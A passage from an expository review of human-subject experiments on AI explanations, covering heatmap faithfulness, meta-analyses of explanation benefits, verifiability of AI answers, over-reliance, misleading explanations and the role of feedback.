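Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but it hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. The 6.6-point difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the study was designed to detect differences of about 8.6 points.

The averages don't show that some people learned to predict the classifier and others didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Someone guessing would have about a 0.6% chance of doing that, so nearly all of them must have learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15 answers. Errors in the heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the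 classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

People who predicted the classifier's answers well often couldn't say what it was doing. Of these 23 people, only 12 described peaks and valleys, while 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put them into words. With 85% correctness, 9 of the 17 people who described the right pattern still predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly, possibly because the shifted heatmap made the pattern harder to apply.

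Colin and colleagues suggest that correct heatmaps may not be enough because they show which part of an image a network uses but not what it responds to there. Highlighting a fox's ear, for example, doesn't show whether the ear's shape or size matters. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, although three tasks are limited evidence for a general rule. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps had the same limitation. They marked the right stretch of the curve, but participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

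Faithfulness is therefore a poor measure of understanding. Baer and colleagues' experiment gives developers a reason to reject a method that often highlights the wrong place, but a method that highlights the right place may still leave most users unable to predict the model. Developers also can't adopt 70% as a general cut-off, because a heatmap that covers the right region but adds scattered noise elsewhere might also count as 70% correct and be much easier to use than one that is shifted sideways. Every participant saw a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the less correct ones misled people or merely failed to help.

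The task was also artificial in ways that could affect the result in either direction. The typical participant spent about 12 minutes on unfamiliar curves with a single simple rule. A radiologist who has used a classifier for months has had far more time to learn how it behaves. Medical knowledge might help the radiologist guess what matters in a highlighted region, but it could also lead them to assume that the classifier reasons like a doctor. Real classifiers also follow more complicated rules.

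### Ratings and confidence

Hase and Bansal also had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system answered as it did. On tabular data, the composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised prediction accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. In the counterfactual tests, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables. Ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but they did not reliably indicate which explanations had helped.

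*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts, one of them a caption in the image, mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the people shown the least correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group predicted its answers barely better than chance. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. This was the only group in which all the ratings rose with accuracy, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. Within this group, the relationship appeared only among the 23 people who predicted at least 16 answers correctly. Among the other 28, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy, so they gave little sign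 of who had failed to learn the classifier's behaviour. Both subgroups are small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the scores, so the difference needs confirmation in a new experiment.

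## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

A radiologist who can't predict a classifier's output may still notice when it is wrong about a patient. Dozens of experiments have tested whether explanations help people make better decisions when an AI system advises them, and on average the explanations help very little.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but better than people given AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (7,706 participants). If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, these effects are about six points and one point.

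The true benefit may be even smaller than one point. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher when, for example, researchers don't report how they assigned people to groups or exclude many participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, too few to show that poor methods caused the larger effects. Without those four studies, the average fell to 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). The effects of feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactual explanations did not differ reliably.

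An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found no effect of adding explanations to AI predictions. The two results are compatible because the earlier analysis covered only nine articles and, according to Haag, its estimate was similarly small but not statistically significant.

Neither analysis shows whether people catch errors, because both pool overall accuracy, which also rises when people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. To show whether people catch errors, researchers have to report results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong.

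### Right advice and wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests whether explanations help people use AI advice about used cars. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the AI's overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

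The gain came from cases where the AI was right. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice (37.7%, against 40.0% without). Accepting all of the advice would have given 75% correct decisions, more than any of the four groups averaged (61.8% to 66.9%). When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

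Showing people the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details made them worse at rejecting wrong advice when the two conclusions agreed. They rejected 25.0% of it, compared with 37.5% for people who weren't shown the separate conclusions. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two conclusions agreed.

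Some explanations make people copy a model's errors more often. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, had 1,200 crowd workers identify three easily confused species of wild bee. When the AI had misidentified a photograph, people who saw only its prediction agreed with it 47% of the time, and people who also saw its confidence agreed 52% of the time. Two kinds of explanation that marked visual concepts as relevant or irrelevant made little difference, with agreement at 48% and 45%. Agreement rose to 63% and 69% with two other kinds, which showed the three most similar training photographs that the AI had classified as the same species.

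People identified more bees correctly with the AI's help than without it, but the explanations didn't noticeably add to that benefit. Participants also didn't seem to learn from the explanations, because when they worked alone again, they were no more accurate than at the start.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from an experiment with professionals. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps from the AI that marked possible defects. In a second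 experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

The table shows average results as percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
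|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The factory workers with heatmaps followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones than those without, and 73.1% of them outperformed the AI alone. They took no longer, at about five seconds per board. This result is better than the averages in the meta-analyses suggest, and it comes from people doing a task modeled on their real job.

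However, the figures for wrong predictions rest on only five images. The AI found 92.9% of the 28 defective boards and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which works out at two missed defects and three false alarms. The heatmaps led the average worker to correct about half an error more out of those five, and to overrule about ten fewer of the 195 correct predictions. Most of the improvement therefore came from accepting correct predictions, though the workers, unlike the car buyers, didn't also become more willing to accept wrong ones.

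The radiologists did better with heatmaps, but not at catching the AI's errors. Their AI also made five errors, and they overruled slightly fewer of them with heatmaps than without. They found the same share of lesions with or without them, so their whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 14 to about 10 among the 43 X-rays without a lesion. This would spare some patients a needless scan, but a hospital that relies on its radiologists to correct the AI would have no reason to add these heatmaps.

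### Checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, published before Senoner and colleagues' results, makes an argument that could account for the difference. It argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they make it easier to check whether the AI's answer is correct. Information about how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't make this easier.

An explanation can help people catch a model's errors if it lets them check the answer without doing the whole task themselves. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out but gives no explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to check whether the path crosses a wall. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if an AI classifies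 a film review as positive and highlights "wowed" and "engaging", the reader still has to read the whole review, because it may end by calling the film terrible.

When checking is easy, even a poor AI can be useful. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the accuracy of a person working alone. A person who can always tell whether the AI's answer is right will accept the right answers and work out the rest, so their accuracy will be

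$$a+(1-a)h,$$

provided they do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. In the paper's example, an AI that names only 10% of images correctly raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. Without a way to check, the person could do no better than to ignore the AI.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. If a check takes effort $c$ and catches an error with probability $q$, and an uncaught error costs $L$, then a check pays only if

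$$c<(1-a)\,qL .$$

The factory's AI was wrong on 2.5% of the boards. If each uncaught error meant ten minutes of extra work, even a perfect check would save an average of only 15 seconds per board. A worker might reasonably skip a full inspection but still glance at a highlighted spot. Checking may take people more time than it saves, so those who accept wrong advice are not necessarily lazy or gullible.

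*In Search of Verifiability* supports the account by sorting 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and the person and the AI together always did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did better than either alone only three times, and in those cases they also did so without the explanations. However, the researchers who proposed the account also decided which explanations allowed checking, and they could see the results when they did so.

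A more direct test is to vary how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) did this in five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for good performance all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, and in some conditions explanations reduced over-reliance. This is good evidence that effort and reward matter, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can recognise a valid path, and few real decisions are as easy to check.

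### How well the account fits

The account fits the factory result well. A worker who sees a highlighted spot can compare it with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. This takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers. A radiologist who sees a highlighted shadow still has to judge whether it is a lesion, and has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. Senoner and colleagues didn't test this interpretation, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

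*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that explanations of an AI's used-car advice failed to help people catch its errors because they described how the AI reached the advice but added no evidence about the car.

The bee photographs seem consistent with the account, even though similar examples give people something to compare, because the AI had classified all the examples in the same way as the photograph in question. *In Search of Verifiability* discusses an AI that has to say which of a maze's three exits is closest. Showing a path to the recommended exit doesn't help much, because the person can't tell whether another exit is closer. The paper predicts that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. By the same reasoning, people choosing among three species would need similar photographs of all three, which nobody in the bee experiment had alongside the prediction.

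If this is right, whether heatmaps or examples work better depends on the task, because the same kind of explanation can let people check the model's answer in one task but not in another. That would explain why Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation.

*In Search of Verifiability* also warns that explanations that don't let people check the AI's answer tend to increase trust whether or not the AI is right, but this part of the account is less well supported. The similar bees apparently had this effect. The marked visual concepts did not, although they were no better for checking the answer. An explanation that people find unhelpful or hard to read may have no effect.

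People can also catch an error by noticing a bad reason, without checking the answer itself. If a heatmap for a cancer diagnosis highlights the timestamp in the corner of the X-ray, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. *In Search of Verifiability* gives two reasons this rarely helps in practice. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, so the explanation doesn't make people suspicious. And a model with a bad reason may still be right, since a patient whose X-ray has a timestamp may well have cancer. The radiologist then has to read the X-ray from scratch and saves no time. The heatmap would be far more useful to a developer, who needs to know that the classifier relies on timestamps but doesn't have to make the diagnosis.

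### Showing people the evidence

When people need to check an AI's answer, it may be better to give them evidence about the case than reasons for the AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people who used an AI to fact-check claims. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based each verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation, just the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

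In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so in the main experiment, the researchers asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change these rates. People used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32% with explanations of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. They named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than any other source, including the AI's explanations.

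Participants checked less when they had explanations. Without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. But participants with explanations didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. For the windmill claim, the explanation showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation. The original said that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

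This result is encouraging, but every group had access to the evidence, so it doesn't show that access reduces over-reliance. Participants separated right from wrong verdicts much better than the car buyers did, but they had the easier option of asking for more research, while the car buyers had to commit to an answer. The documents were short and in the same window, and the researchers had told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could mislead people by quoting evidence selectively, which would be harder to notice in longer documents.

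### When the explanation itself is wrong

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that for a single decision, an explanation doesn't much need to be faithful, as long as it lets people check the answer. For example, if a path through a maze is valid, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. But what people learn from an explanation can also affect their later decisions.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested what happens when an AI gives correct advice with an incorrect explanation. Their 160 participants classified buildings by architectural style, with explanations in words. The incorrect explanations made people less accurate while they worked with the AI, and worse at the task afterwards without it. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, and attribute it to people adopting the flawed reasoning in the explanations.

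Other experiments had similar results. Baer and colleagues describe a bird identification study in which incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the AI's advice was accurate.

In these experiments, an "incorrect" explanation is one that is wrong about the task, whether or not it is faithful to the model. If a classifier diagnoses cancer from timestamps in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation would teach a trainee radiologist nothing about cancer, and might lead them to look in the corner. An explanation could also describe a tumour's features correctly but be unfaithful because the classifier never used them. Tests of faithfulness therefore don't protect people from learning bad reasons, although they would at least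 show a developer that the model uses them.

Wrong advice misleads people more when it comes with a persuasive explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed people news headlines with AI-generated explanations of why the headlines were true or false. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a bare incorrect label did. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, which reduced the effect. This protects readers only when the flaw is in the logic, where they can see it, and not when a valid argument starts from a false claim.

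### Learning where the model fails

People can also learn from experience when to distrust an AI, even if they can't check its answer in a particular case. A photographer can learn that a camera's automatic exposure fails in snow without knowing how the camera chooses it. Most experiments give people no chance to learn this way. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

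When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Because the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI, the first result doesn't mean that people did worse than they would have with the AI's advice but no explanations. The result with feedback rests on only 24 measurements, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may account for it. Still, the typical experiment has about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, which is very different from the situation of a radiologist who later learns which patients had cancer.

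Someone who already knows the model's weaknesses can also tell people about them directly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, these descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people identify the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. For the X-ray classifier, someone might tell radiologists that it often misses cancer when the image has no timestamp. Radiologists could use that warning without seeing a heatmap, but somebody would first have to discover the weakness.
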